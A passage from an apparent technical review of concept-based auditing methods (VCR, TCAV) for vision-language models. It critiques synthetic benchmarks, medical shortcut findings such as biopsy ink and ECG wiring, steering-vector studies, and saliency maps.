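The second formula would be correct if it didn't divide $N_{\text{neg}}$ by 2, so the division may be a misprint. The description of a later experiment supports this reading, because a feature with a correlation of −0.8 appears there in 90% of the negative images, while the printed formula would give 45%.

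If the code contains the same mistake, the comparison with VCR is still valid, because Janizek and colleagues measured the effects after training rather than inferring them from the nominal correlations. But no training set would then have contained a feature unrelated to the label, so the benchmark would be a poor check of whether VCR gives irrelevant features a score near zero.

### How well the scores matched

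Each of the 400 models gives two points, one per feature. Over these 800 points, the correlation between VCR's score and the measured effect was 0.53. The correlation was above 0.6 for each of the six pairs that don't involve position, but there was no significant positive correlation for left/right or top/bottom. Janizek and colleagues found the same general trend when they trained the fourth-from-last block instead, and when they used OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct.

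These correlations are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. If the true effects were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, a score that gave only their signs would have a correlation of 0.95 with them. The pooled correlation of 0.53 means a straight line through all the points explains 28% of the variation in the effects.

The reported p-value of about $10^{-49}$ wrongly treats the 800 points as independent. The ten models in a condition were trained on resamples of the same 400 images, and all models for a pair share their test images and CLIP labels. The two features in a model also have opposite training correlations. Success on six of the eight pairs is a better guide to how VCR would do on a new kind of feature.

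Even six successes may be a generous count, because two of them depend on words chosen after seeing the scores. "Empty", "filled", "striped" and "solid" did not get significant scores, so Janizek and colleagues looked at the top-ranked words and used "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube" instead. The new words make sense for these pictures, but choosing words that already score high favours the method. It would have been fairer to choose the words using half of the replicates and test them on the other half. An auditor who had tested only "striped" would have missed a feature that the model used.

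The benchmark follows one word, such as "red", across many models, whereas a real auditor compares thousands of words in one model. VCR had a vocabulary of 10,000 words in these tests, but Janizek and colleagues don't report how high "red" ranked in the models that depended on it, or how many irrelevant words ranked above it.

### Why position might have failed

The first check is whether the models learned to use position at all. If training one late block didn't make the answer depend on left and right, all the measured effects would be close to zero, leaving nothing for VCR to detect. If the effects were large, the problem could be in the CLIP labels, the last-token activation or the linear fit.

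There is good evidence against the labels. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested CLIP on photographs of one or two objects, with captions that differed only in the position they gave. On one set of photographs, two sizes of the original CLIP chose the right caption 47% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for people. When the researchers edited objects to be red, yellow, green or blue, the four CLIP-type models they tested always chose the right colour. VCR likewise succeeded with red and green and failed with position.

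Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, compare four sizes of OpenCLIP. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet rises from 63% to 78%, while accuracy at telling left from right stays between 50.0% and 50.5%. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem is geometric, and prove for an idealised version of CLIP that no space in which cosines measure similarity can correctly represent both the content of an image and the location of objects. In addition, VCR scores single words, and "left" can also mean "departed", "right" "correct", and "top" a piece of clothing.

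CLIP is also biased towards the centre of an image, but that probably isn't responsible here. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a small OpenCLIP model correctly reported both objects in a photograph 66% of the time when the main object was near the centre, but only 11% when it was off-centre. The left and right ellipses in VCR's test images are about equally far from the centre, so this bias shouldn't favour either side. It could matter for skin photographs, where a pen mark near the edge might get a low score for "ink".

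The last-token activation is a plausible cause because LMMs often keep location information elsewhere. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* that LMMs attach an object's location to the word for that object in the middle layers. Changing this location information in 11 models flipped a median of nearly two thirds of the left/right answers, compared with 30% for random changes of the same size. VCR's prompt, "This image is", contains no word for the object.

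The information does reach the last token in time to affect the answer, but it may not stay there in the same form. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the colour of a square at a given position. They then replaced the last token's activation with one from a run on another image and question. Up to layer 19, this did not change the answer. At layers 20 to 22, the model gave the colour of the square in the original image at the position asked about in the other run. From layer 23, it gave the other run's answer, so the activation now transferred the answer instead of the position. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) found a similar path in three other LMMs, from the image tokens to the words for the objects and then to the last token.

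This explanation doesn't fit VCR's benchmark well, though, because the correct answer there depends on position. For example, the model has to say "positive" when the ellipse is on the left. The last token's activation at the final block determines whether the model says "positive" or "negative", so if moving the ellipse changes the answer, it must also change that activation. A linear probe trained with correct labels should therefore be able to detect that change. If the measured effects were large, the CLIP labels are the most likely cause.

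One comparison would settle much of this. The drawing program knows where every ellipse is, so one could replace the CLIP scores for "left" with ones and zeros and refit the probe, using the same activations and gradients:

| Result with the exact labels | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|
| VCR's scores now follow the measured effects | CLIP labels |
| The linear probe fails on new images, but a nonlinear one succeeds | Linear fit |
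| Both probes fail on new images | Position missing from the activation |
| The linear probe succeeds, but the scores are still wrong | Direction that predicts position without matching its effect |

Until someone does this, we cannot tell from a low VCR score for a position word whether the model uses position. Janizek and colleagues recommend saliency maps for such features.

### Auditing by correlation alone

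Janizek and colleagues compared VCR with a simpler method that doesn't use activations or gradients. They modelled it on MA-MONET ("model auditing with MONET"). MONET is a CLIP-type model for dermatology, trained on 105,550 images with descriptions from the medical literature (Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, 2023, *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*). Dermatologists checked its concept labels, which were more accurate than those of models trained on earlier hand-labelled collections.

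MA-MONET scores each photograph for a list of concepts and checks which concepts correlate with the audited model's output. It can also use the model's loss in place of the output. The loss is high when the model gives the correct diagnosis a low probability, so these correlations show which kinds of photographs the model tends to get wrong. A VCR score for "malignant" doesn't show this.

The baseline in the synthetic tests uses OpenCLIP instead of MONET. Its score for a word is the correlation between the word's column of CLIP labels and the LMM's probability of "positive" across the test images. On the balanced test set, this baseline tended to match the measured effects slightly better than VCR. Janizek and colleagues explain that the baseline has less noise because it doesn't have to learn a CAV from a small number of images.

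The design of the test also favours the baseline. If a feature appears in half of the images and has the effect $\Delta$, its correlation with the output probability is

$$r = \frac{\Delta}{2s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of that probability. Imperfect CLIP labels weaken this correlation, but the baseline is still close to being the measured effect in different units. It even uses the same images and output probabilities. VCR instead differentiates the log-probability of "positive", and only at the activations these images produce.

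Janizek and colleagues also say the baseline works here because the training and test images have similar distributions. That can't be the whole reason, since the test images were balanced even when the training images were not. The baseline works because the two features are independent in the test images. An auditor who can arrange this independence may not need a model's activations.

### When the probe images mislead

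Real collections of medical images are rarely balanced this way. For a second experiment, Janizek and colleagues made the two features occur together often in the probe images, although they had rarely done so in training. They left out the two position pairs. In each of the other six pairs, the first feature was "reliable" and appeared in every positive image and no negative ones. The second was "spurious" and appeared in 10% of the positive images and 90% of the negative ones in training, but in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones in the probe set.

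With red as the reliable feature and green as the spurious one, and equal numbers of positive and negative images, the two sets look like this:

| Image contains | Label | Training images | Probe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only red | Positive | 180 | 20 |
| Red and green | Positive | 20 | 80 |
| Only green | Negative | 180 | 20 |
| Neither | Negative | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the model learns that red is strong evidence for "positive" and green is weaker evidence for "negative", with a score of $D = 4r - g$, where $r$ and $g$ are 1 if the colour is present and 0 otherwise. Adding green to an image lowers the score by 1. But of the 100 probe images with green, 80 also contain red, so their average score is (80 × 3 + 20 × (−1))/100 = 2.2. Of the 100 without green, only 20 contain red, so their average is (20 × 4 + 80 × 0)/100 = 0.8. Because the average is higher with green, the baseline wrongly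 identifies green as evidence for "positive". More generally, it gets the sign wrong whenever green's effect is less than 0.6 times as strong as red's.

VCR can avoid this error if the model's activations represent the two colours separately. If the activation consists of the two numbers $r$ and $g$, the probe for green learns the direction $(0, 1)$, because $g$ alone predicts the labels exactly. The derivative of $D$ along this direction is −1, which is the correct effect.

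In 60 models, ten for each pair, VCR gave the spurious feature a negative score in 92% of cases, while the baseline did so in only 18%. The baseline therefore did far worse than guessing on this feature, as one would expect if the co-occurrence skewed its scores. For the reliable feature, VCR gave the expected positive score in 98% of cases and the baseline in 100%. Janizek and colleagues saw a similar trend with the smaller model and when they trained a different block.

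VCR succeeds in the example because its probe cancels the influence of the other feature, which the difference in means does not do. Red is present in 80% of the probe images with green and 20% of those without, so the difference in means for green is $(0.6, 1)$. Moving along it changes the score by 4 × 0.6 − 1 = +1.4, which is exactly the baseline's error.

The 92% figure also has weaknesses. Janizek and colleagues designed the spurious feature to have a negative effect and counted a negative score as correct without measuring the feature's effect in that model. Red alone predicts every training label, so a model could have ignored green. In that case, a negative score for green would be wrong but still be counted as correct.

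Such an error is plausible because Nicolson and colleagues found that the direction for one colour can point away from those for other colours. If VCR's direction for green were $(-0.3, 1)$ and the model used only red, with $D = 4r$, green would get a score of −1.2 (before scaling the direction to length one) despite having no effect. In both experiments, the two features always had opposite training correlations, so a method that detected only one and gave the other the opposite sign would do well. Training some models with two features that both predict "positive", or with one that is irrelevant, would rule this out.

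An auditor could also easily improve the baseline by predicting the output from the CLIP labels for red and green together, instead of correlating it with each separately. In the example, with accurate labels, this gives green its correct effect of −1 without using the activations. The experiment therefore shows that simple correlations can fail badly, but not that an auditor needs the model's internals to do better. VCR's advantage is that the auditor doesn't need to know which other feature to include, as long as the activations represent it.

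Skin photographs are much harder than these images, which differ mostly in one or two features. The OpenFlamingo models are also small and date from 2023, and Janizek and colleagues haven't shown that the results hold for larger, newer LMMs that process image tokens alongside the text. The models learned to depend on each feature through a short round of training in one late block, whereas a shortcut learned during a model's original training may involve many layers.

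Auditors can often use only MA-MONET on a commercial model. It needs only images and the model's answers, so an auditor could apply it to GPT-4o through an API, whereas VCR can only examine an open model that behaves similarly. The auditor could reduce the risk of misleading correlations by choosing photographs in which ink is equally common on benign and malignant lesions. It would be better to submit each photograph with and without an added pen mark and compare the answers, which tests the effect of ink directly and also works through an API.

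## What the method found in skin and chest images

*Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that some dermatology AI systems do worse on darker skin, which researchers partly attribute to a shortage of such images in the data. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4o better at classifying lesions on darker skin but worse at classifying them on lighter skin. The decline on lighter skin was puzzling, because examples might be expected to help or at least do no harm. Janizek and colleagues applied VCR to this result.

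### What worked examples did to GPT-4o

The photographs came from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a public collection in which a biopsy confirmed every diagnosis. Dermatologists grade skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Xu and colleagues used 208 photographs of types I and II, 49 of which showed malignant lesions, and 207 of types V and VI, 48 of which did. They kept 104 photographs for testing and drew the worked examples from the other 311.

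Without examples, GPT-4o called lesions malignant about equally often in both groups. With examples, it did so roughly 10 percentage points more often for darker skin, even though the examples had the same share of malignant lesions in both groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a gap of around 20 points in the same direction without examples, and adding them narrowed it slightly.

Xu and colleagues measured GPT-4o's performance with the F1 score,

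$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of malignant lesions the model finds, $FN$ the number it misses and $FP$ the number of false alarms. F1 rose for darker skin and fell for lighter skin. This happened whether the examples showed only darker skin, only lighter skin or equal numbers of both, so the skin colour in the examples can't be the whole explanation. They published the scores as curves, without exact values.

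The test set was small, with about 12 malignant lesions per group by one of the paper's reviewers' estimates. If a model finds 6 of the 12 and raises 6 false alarms, its F1 is 0.50, and finding one more malignant lesion raises it to 0.56. F1 can also rise just because a model labels lesions malignant more readily. Labeling all 52 lesions in a group malignant gives an F1 of 0.38, higher than the 0.29 for finding 2 of the 12 with no false alarms. Some of the improvement on darker skin may therefore come from GPT-4o labeling lesions there malignant more readily.

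The same reviewer objected that three runs were too few and that the wording of the prompt might have influenced the results. Xu and colleagues replied that internal tests with other wordings had shown the same general trends, but that they hadn't varied the prompt systematically.

Another of their experiments shows that LMMs can learn something different about each group from a prompt. When malignant examples were more common for one skin type than for the other, the models' predictions for the two groups diverged by up to 30 points. The models could also identify skin type very accurately without any examples. They were much worse at identifying a patient's sex from chest radiographs, and there the largest difference in predictions between the sexes was closer to 10 points.

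### A stand-in for GPT-4o

VCR can't run on GPT-4o, so Janizek and colleagues studied OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct instead. As with GPT-4o, examples improved the model's performance on darker skin and worsened it on lighter skin, averaged over three draws of examples. The researchers call OpenFlamingo a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study because they share a trait with a species that is harder to examine.

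The open model had to accept several images in one prompt, which ruled out most medical LMMs. Xu and colleagues had tried Med-Flamingo, a medical model based on OpenFlamingo, but it did not reliably follow their answer format.

Choosing a model because it shows the pattern makes it more likely that the resemblance is due to chance, especially with so few malignant lesions. The findings about ink therefore apply to OpenFlamingo and are at most a hypothesis about GPT-4o.

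### From "tattoo" to surgical ink

Janizek and colleagues ran VCR on OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of skin type and prompt. In every ranking except the one for lighter skin with worked examples, "tattoo", "Purpura/Petechiae" or both were among the top words that raised the probability of "malignant" and passed the significance test.

Neither word suggests a surgical marking. Janizek and colleagues recognised the feature only when they looked at the photographs with the highest and lowest values for each word. Those with the highest values showed biopsy markings in blue and purple ink. The researchers then predicted that adding such ink would raise the score for "malignant" in the same three settings but not in the fourth.

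To test this, they asked Gemini 3 to generate close-ups of lighter and darker skin in the style of a dermatology textbook. They drew four dots with a radius of 30 pixels at random positions on each image, in the same purple for both skin types. They made ten variants of each image by rotating it up to 15 degrees, shifting it by up to a tenth of its size and cropping it slightly.

The prompt with examples contained 4 malignant and 12 benign photographs from DDI, in shuffled order and balanced across the two skin types. The prompt without examples still included two sentences showing the possible answers, one ending in "benign" and one in "malignant", but no photographs except the test image. For each setting, Janizek and colleagues computed

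$$\Delta = \overline{\log p(\text{malignant})}_{\text{dots}} - \overline{\log p(\text{malignant})}_{\text{no dots}},$$

with the log-probability divided by the number of tokens, as in VCR. The results matched the prediction:

| Skin type | Prompt | Ink-related word among the significant top words | Dots raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | No examples | Yes | Yes |
| Darker | With examples | Yes | Yes |
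| Lighter | No examples | Yes | Yes |
| Lighter | With examples | No | No |

This is the strongest evidence that VCR can find something real in a medical task. The prediction specified both where the dots should have an effect and where they should not, and an auditor who knew only that models often respond to ink would not have predicted the exception. Poor visibility probably doesn't explain the exception, because dark purple stands out more on light skin than on dark skin.

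### Were the dots ink or lesions?

The generated images contain no lesions because Janizek and colleagues wanted a neutral background. But the model still had to complete a sentence about "this lesion", and the dots are the only things in the picture that could be one. The model may have treated them as dark spots on the skin instead of as a doctor's marks. If so, the higher score would be a reasonable response to a strange picture rather than a shortcut.

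A better test would add the marks beside real lesions that a biopsy has shown to be benign. Dots in other colours would show whether purple matters, and dots placed outside the skin area would show whether the model reacts to any added object. The dots' size relative to the image also matters, but Janizek and colleagues don't give the size of the images on which they drew them. Four dots of that radius would cover about 23% of an image 224 pixels wide, but only 1% of one 1,024 pixels wide.

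Like VCR's task score, the measurement covers "malignant" alone, so the dots may have made "benign" more likely too.

The contrast between the settings also needs its own test. Suppose the dots raise the score on lighter skin by 0.10 without examples and by 0.05 with them, each with a standard error of 0.04. (These numbers are invented, since the real effects appear only in a plot.) The first effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero and the second only 1.25, so one is significant and the other isn't. But the difference between them is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.057, which is no evidence that examples changed anything. To show that examples affect the two skin types differently, one should estimate

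$$\big(\Delta^{\text{dark}}_{\text{examples}} - \Delta^{\text{dark}}_{\text{none}}\big) - \big(\Delta^{\text{light}}_{\text{examples}} - \Delta^{\text{light}}_{\text{none}}\big)$$

and its uncertainty. Janizek and colleagues describe an analysis of each $\Delta$ separately.

The rankings have a similar problem. A word like "tattoo" can drop out of the top list because the LMM responds less to ink, because the refitted CAV represents ink less well, or because the scores of other words have risen. Comparing the "tattoo" scores directly, and each probe's accuracy on new photographs, would help separate these cases.

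The ten variants of each image are not ten independent images. If $m$ variants have a correlation of $\rho$ in their scores, the variance of the average is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

times as large as it would be for independent images. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 8.2, so a test that ignores the correlation makes $t$ about 2.9 times too large. A $t$ of 4 would really be 1.4. Janizek and colleagues don't report how many images they generated, or whether their bootstrap resampled whole images or individual variants. On the other hand, each image with dots has a matching one without them, and analysing the matched differences would make the test more sensitive.

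### Does ink explain the gap between skin types?

Ink may explain why OpenFlamingo's performance fell on lighter skin. If ink is more common on malignant lesions in DDI, the model lost a useful clue when it stopped responding to ink there. On darker skin, the model responded to ink both with and without examples, so ink doesn't explain why its performance improved, unless the strength of the response changed.

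Even the first half of this explanation is untested. Janizek and colleagues don't report how often ink appears on benign and malignant lesions of each skin type, and they didn't measure how the accuracy gap changes without the ink. An auditor could edit the ink out of the test photographs and repeat the comparison. If examples still made the model worse on lighter skin, the cause would have to be something other than the ink.

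Janizek and colleagues suggest that the example photographs may show ink in different proportions for the two skin types. This is plausible because Xu and colleagues found that models learn different malignancy rates for different groups from a prompt. An easy test would be to choose examples in which ink is equally common on benign and malignant lesions of both skin types, then reverse the association between ink and malignancy for one group.

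Each ink experiment apparently used a single set of 16 examples, so the effect may also depend on which photographs were in that set. Repeating the test with many sets would show how much the effect varies and whether the amount of ink in the examples predicts the result.

### Faces and scalps

Janizek and colleagues also looked for features that lower the malignancy score, this time in OpenFlamingo-4B with worked examples. The top words included "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair". For "neck", the highest-ranked photographs showed faces and necks. For "hair", they showed scalps rather than just any hairy skin.

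They tested the idea again on generated images, but only with lighter skin. The average score for "malignant" was significantly lower for images of both faces and scalps than for images of plain skin. They conclude that lesions on these backgrounds received lower predictions than "identical lesions" on plain skin, and warn that this bias could lead to missed diagnoses.

The experiment doesn't support that wording, because the skin images had no lesions on them. It shows that OpenFlamingo-4B gives "malignant" a lower probability when shown a face or scalp than when shown a patch of plain skin. This may be partly because a sentence about a lesion fits a portrait badly. The result doesn't rule out that "benign" became less likely too.

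Pictures of faces also differ from close-ups of skin in distance, lighting and sharpness, and they contain eyes and mouths. It is unclear how well the experiment controlled for these differences, because the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the comparison images. According to the main text, they were newly generated pictures of faces and necks, but according to the appendix, Janizek and colleagues pasted the skin patches onto pictures of faces. Pasting would at least keep the skin the same. The researchers used a t-test for independent samples on these images, so the ten variants of each one may have inflated the significance here as well.

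It is debatable whether body site is a shortcut, since dermatologists also take it into account. Basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, occurs mostly on the head and neck. A model that lowers its malignancy score for lesions there would be using relevant information in the wrong direction, or may have learned this pattern from photographs in which facial lesions were mostly benign. Testing whether this could harm patients would require pasting the same malignant lesion onto images of a face, a scalp and an arm, and comparing the model's answers.

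### "Wiring" in chest radiographs

Janizek and colleagues took 200 normal and 200 abnormal frontal chest radiographs from CheXpert, a large public collection. They gave OpenFlamingo-4B no examples and asked it to complete a sentence saying whether the radiograph was normal or abnormal. One of the top words was "wiring", and the radiographs with the highest values for it showed the leads of heart monitors, pacemakers and, in one case, a pump that supports the heart.

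They call this an obvious shortcut, because such devices show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. The interpretation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by adding or removing devices. Patients with devices are also more likely to have visible disease, so the "wiring" direction could partly represent signs of illness. Editing the leads out of some radiographs would show how much the model's answer depends on them.

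The pacemaker case is less clear than the ink case because of the question. Many people would call a radiograph with a pacemaker abnormal even if the lungs are healthy, so a model that does the same may be answering the question as worded. A question about a particular disease, such as pneumonia, would make it easier to tell a shortcut from a sensible reason.

### Misleading names in practice

"Tattoo", "Purpura/Petechiae" and "hair" were poor descriptions of what the top photographs had in common. "Wiring" was closer, but an auditor who didn't look at the radiographs might not have guessed that it referred to a heart pump.

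Looking at top images is a weaker check than it seems. For the chest radiographs, Janizek and colleagues displayed the seven images with the highest CLIP scores and the seven with the lowest. These images show what CLIP associates with "wiring", but the ranking of concepts depends on the direction the probe found in the LMM. If that direction mixes wires with signs of illness, the images with the highest CLIP scores won't reveal it. An auditor should therefore also sort new images by $\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}$, the position of the LMM's activation along the CAV, and check whether the same kind of image scores highest.

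According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a probe matches its intended concept, and probes are more likely to capture spurious correlations than to represent only that concept.

### Concept directions in newer medical models

OpenFlamingo dates from 2023 and wasn't built for medicine. Researchers have since studied directions in the activations of several specialised models, using methods other than VCR.

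The most direct parallel is work on Harrison.Rad 1.5, a radiology LMM trained on about 6.5 million studies. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) fitted directions for medical findings at the last prompt token, as VCR does, but used labelled images and differences in means. On new images, the directions for 17 chest findings had an average AUC of 0.873, meaning that a random image with the finding lay further along the direction than a random image without it 87% of the time, on average. For 24 bone and joint findings, the average AUC was 0.895. They fitted the chest directions separately from the bone and joint directions so that a direction wouldn't simply distinguish chests from bones.

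Mall and colleagues point out that a probe may read a finding that the model doesn't use, so their procedure also includes a steering test. They assign each finding to the layer where its probe is strongest, but the finding may influence the answer most at a different layer.

*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a named direction can appear to work. The researchers tried to improve pneumonia diagnosis in three chest X-ray models by adding a vector to the models' activations. One vector was the average difference between 30 statements that a patient has pneumonia and 30 that the patient doesn't. Another came from 30 radiographs with pneumonia and 30 normal ones. A third, meant as a control, contrasted "yes" and "no" answers and had nothing to do with lungs.

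They tested the models on 624 children's radiographs, 390 of which showed pneumonia. The table gives the F1 scores, first with a fixed threshold for saying "yes" and then with a threshold chosen separately for each condition on other images:

| Model and threshold | No vector | Pneumonia text | Pneumonia images | Yes/no control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, fixed | 0.576 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
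| MedGemma, chosen | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| CheXOne, chosen | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.852 | 0.807 |
| NV-Reason, chosen | 0.769 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.798 |

With the fixed threshold, the pneumonia vectors appeared to give MedGemma a large improvement, but the control matched it, as did choosing a suitable threshold without any vector. For CheXOne, the fixed-threshold results with all three vectors were within or near the range that Farina and colleagues got from 20 random vectors. They warn that a vector labelled "pneumonia" may not encode pneumonia.

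Only NV-Reason clearly benefited once the threshold could change, and its starting point was very low. A model that diagnosed pneumonia in all 624 children would also have an F1 of 0.769, since 780/1,014 = 0.769. NV-Reason also gave "yes" and "no" very little probability before steering, so the scores came from comparing two words it was unlikely to write.

Given these results, the high score for "tattoo" could also come from overlap with a general tendency to answer "malignant". To test this, an auditor could take a layer before the final block, where more than this overlap can matter, remove the part of the CAV that lies along an answer direction, and check whether the rest still has an effect. Xu and colleagues measured GPT-4o's gains and losses with F1, so it would also help to know how much of the change a different threshold would undo.

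A further approach chooses directions by what happens when one removes them, so it doesn't depend on their names. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Theirs had 32,768 directions, of which at most 64 were active at a time. In three models that write chest X-ray reports, they selected about 500 candidates whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then switched off one direction $j$ at a time and measured the average change in the number of errors over $N$ reports:

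$$\Delta^{(j)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\text{errors}_i^{\text{without } j} - \text{errors}_i\big).$$

The researchers suppressed a direction if $\Delta^{(j)}$ was negative, which meant it was contributing to errors, and amplified it if $\Delta^{(j)}$ was positive. This screening step used only 100 reports, so some individual choices were probably due to chance, but the combined changes also improved results on 3,314 new radiographs. A composite measure of report quality rose from 31.5 to 33.2 in RadVLM, from 33.3 to 35.7 in LLaVA-Rad and from 25.0 to 29.2 in CheXOne.

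*PSF-Med* (2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder to study why MedGemma 4B changes its answer when someone rephrases a medical question. This is similar to the problem with worked examples, where the rest of the prompt changes the response to the same photograph.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the directions across their three models. Those that improved reports overlapped strongly, but those linked to invented findings were specific to each model. If shortcuts are also model-specific, an ink direction found in OpenFlamingo is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

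## What concept directions show that saliency maps do not

An auditor who wants to know why an LMM answered "malignant" could also compute a saliency map, an image that shows how much each pixel or region influenced the output. Saliency maps are older than CAVs and don't require concept labels. If the answer depended on a pen mark, a good map would highlight the ink.

### Computing a saliency map

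The simplest map is a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score $S$ that an image classifier gives to a class and computed how fast it changes with each pixel value. If $I_{ijc}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$, the map is

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|.$$

One backward pass computes the saliency map. Because the map uses the absolute value of the gradient, it doesn't show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

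The method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, uses the last convolutional layer instead. This layer outputs several feature maps, which are grids of activations whose cells correspond to regions of the image. Grad-CAM gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, equal to its average gradient over the $Z$ cells, and adds the maps up:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

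Suppose one feature map responds to purple and has a weight of 2, and another responds to hair and has a weight of −1. A cell with a purple activation of 3 and no hair gets the value 6. A cell with a hair activation of 4 and no purple would get −4, but the formula turns negative values into 0. Hair therefore looks irrelevant on the map even though it lowers the score, whereas VCR's scores keep their sign.

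Grad-CAM and TCAV both start from the gradient at a layer. If $G^k_{ij}$ is the gradient at one cell of feature map $k$, and $v^k_{ij}$ is the matching entry of a CAV, the concept sensitivity is

$$\sum_{i,j,k} G^k_{ij}\,v^k_{ij}.$$

This sum runs over all positions and gives one number per concept, whereas a saliency map sums over the features and gives one number per position.

### When the model answers in text

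An LMM has no class score, but Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output, including a word in an answer. An auditor can therefore use the log-probability of "malignant" as the score or, better, the difference between the logits of "malignant" and "benign".

The auditor also has to choose a layer. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for surgical images, takes the gradient of one output token's logit with respect to the visual features at the language model's last layer. These have to be the features that enter the layer, since the layer's output at the image positions can't affect the answer. In Gemma 3, the 256 image tokens give a map of 16 × 16 cells, each 56 pixels wide. OpenFlamingo's 64 visual tokens don't correspond to fixed regions, so the auditor would have to use the vision encoder's patches instead.

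*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review of published uses, warns that claims about location depend on the layer and on how researchers handle tokens and arrange them in a grid. It also finds that some methods described as Grad-CAM actually apply gradients to attention weights.

Longer answers complicate saliency maps further. *GLIMPSE* (2025) runs one backward pass for each generated token and merges the results into one map for the whole response. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes a separate map for each token, and found that earlier words interfere with the maps for later ones. In a caption that mentioned a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate.

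TAM applies a word's output weights to every image token, as if each token were predicting that word. It then subtracts a weighted average of the maps for earlier tokens. On Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM scored about 9% higher than existing methods on a measure that is higher when maps cover the named object and show little activation for words like "the".

This measure doesn't suit an audit. If the LMM outputs "malignant" because of ink, a correct map highlights the ink and would score badly for missing the lesion. Li and colleagues avoided tests that alter the image because the LMM might generate different text. For the skin question, the auditor can keep the answer fixed, alter the image, and measure how the answer's log-probability changes.

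### What a map cannot express

Some features have no particular location. Janizek and colleagues give the example of an image's overall brightness. If the score is $b$ times the average of $n$ pixel values, its derivative is $b/n$ for every pixel, so the saliency map is uniform. After the usual rescaling, the map looks the same whether brightness has a large effect or a tiny one. Body site causes a similar problem, since a face or scalp can fill most of a photograph.

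A saliency map also can't show which property of a highlighted object matters. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, which a network might recognise by its dimples or its round shape. One LMM might respond to purple and another to dots, but the maps for both would highlight the same purple dots. CAVs for "purple" and "dots" could distinguish the two models if the probe images also include purple things that aren't dots and the CLIP labels reflect the difference.

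An LMM's attention map can cover the right region of an image while the model's text gives the wrong attribute. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes such cases.

Each saliency map also describes only one image. Ink appears in a different place in each photograph, so averaging 328 maps would blur it. Kim and colleagues note that someone has to look through the maps and draw the general conclusion. An auditor can average the share of saliency that falls on an object, as Pahde and colleagues did with timestamps, but must first know what to look for and mark it in every image.

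### An experiment with captions

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network depends on. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. A noise parameter $p$ set the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit", would replace the correct caption. They trained four networks with different values of $p$, so each network could learn to use the photograph, the caption or both.

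To find out whether a network relied on the photograph or its caption, the researchers measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. They call this accuracy an approximate ground truth. It is approximate because a network that uses both could still do well without captions, yet give a different answer when a caption is wrong.

They then fitted CAVs for the photographs and for the captions. For the caption CAVs, they used images in which they had shuffled all pixels outside the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the photograph than on the caption, and the photograph's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the photograph's TCAV score both rose with the noise. The TCAV scores therefore matched the approximate ground truth well.

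Fifty people recruited online took part in the human study, which used the networks with $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. The maps came from two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both average gradients over several altered versions of an image. Each person completed six tasks for one network, covering every combination of class and method. In each task, they saw four photographs with their maps and rated the importance of the photograph and the caption on 10-point scales. They also rated their confidence.

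People using the saliency maps correctly identified the more important feature 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led to the right conclusion, the other did not, so an auditor would also have needed to know which type to trust.

The study didn't compare the two approaches directly, because the participants never saw TCAV scores. The researchers also gave TCAV an advantage by choosing in advance which two concepts to compare. Measuring how much saliency fell on the caption would have tested the maps themselves rather than people's ability to read them.

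### Where a map is the better tool

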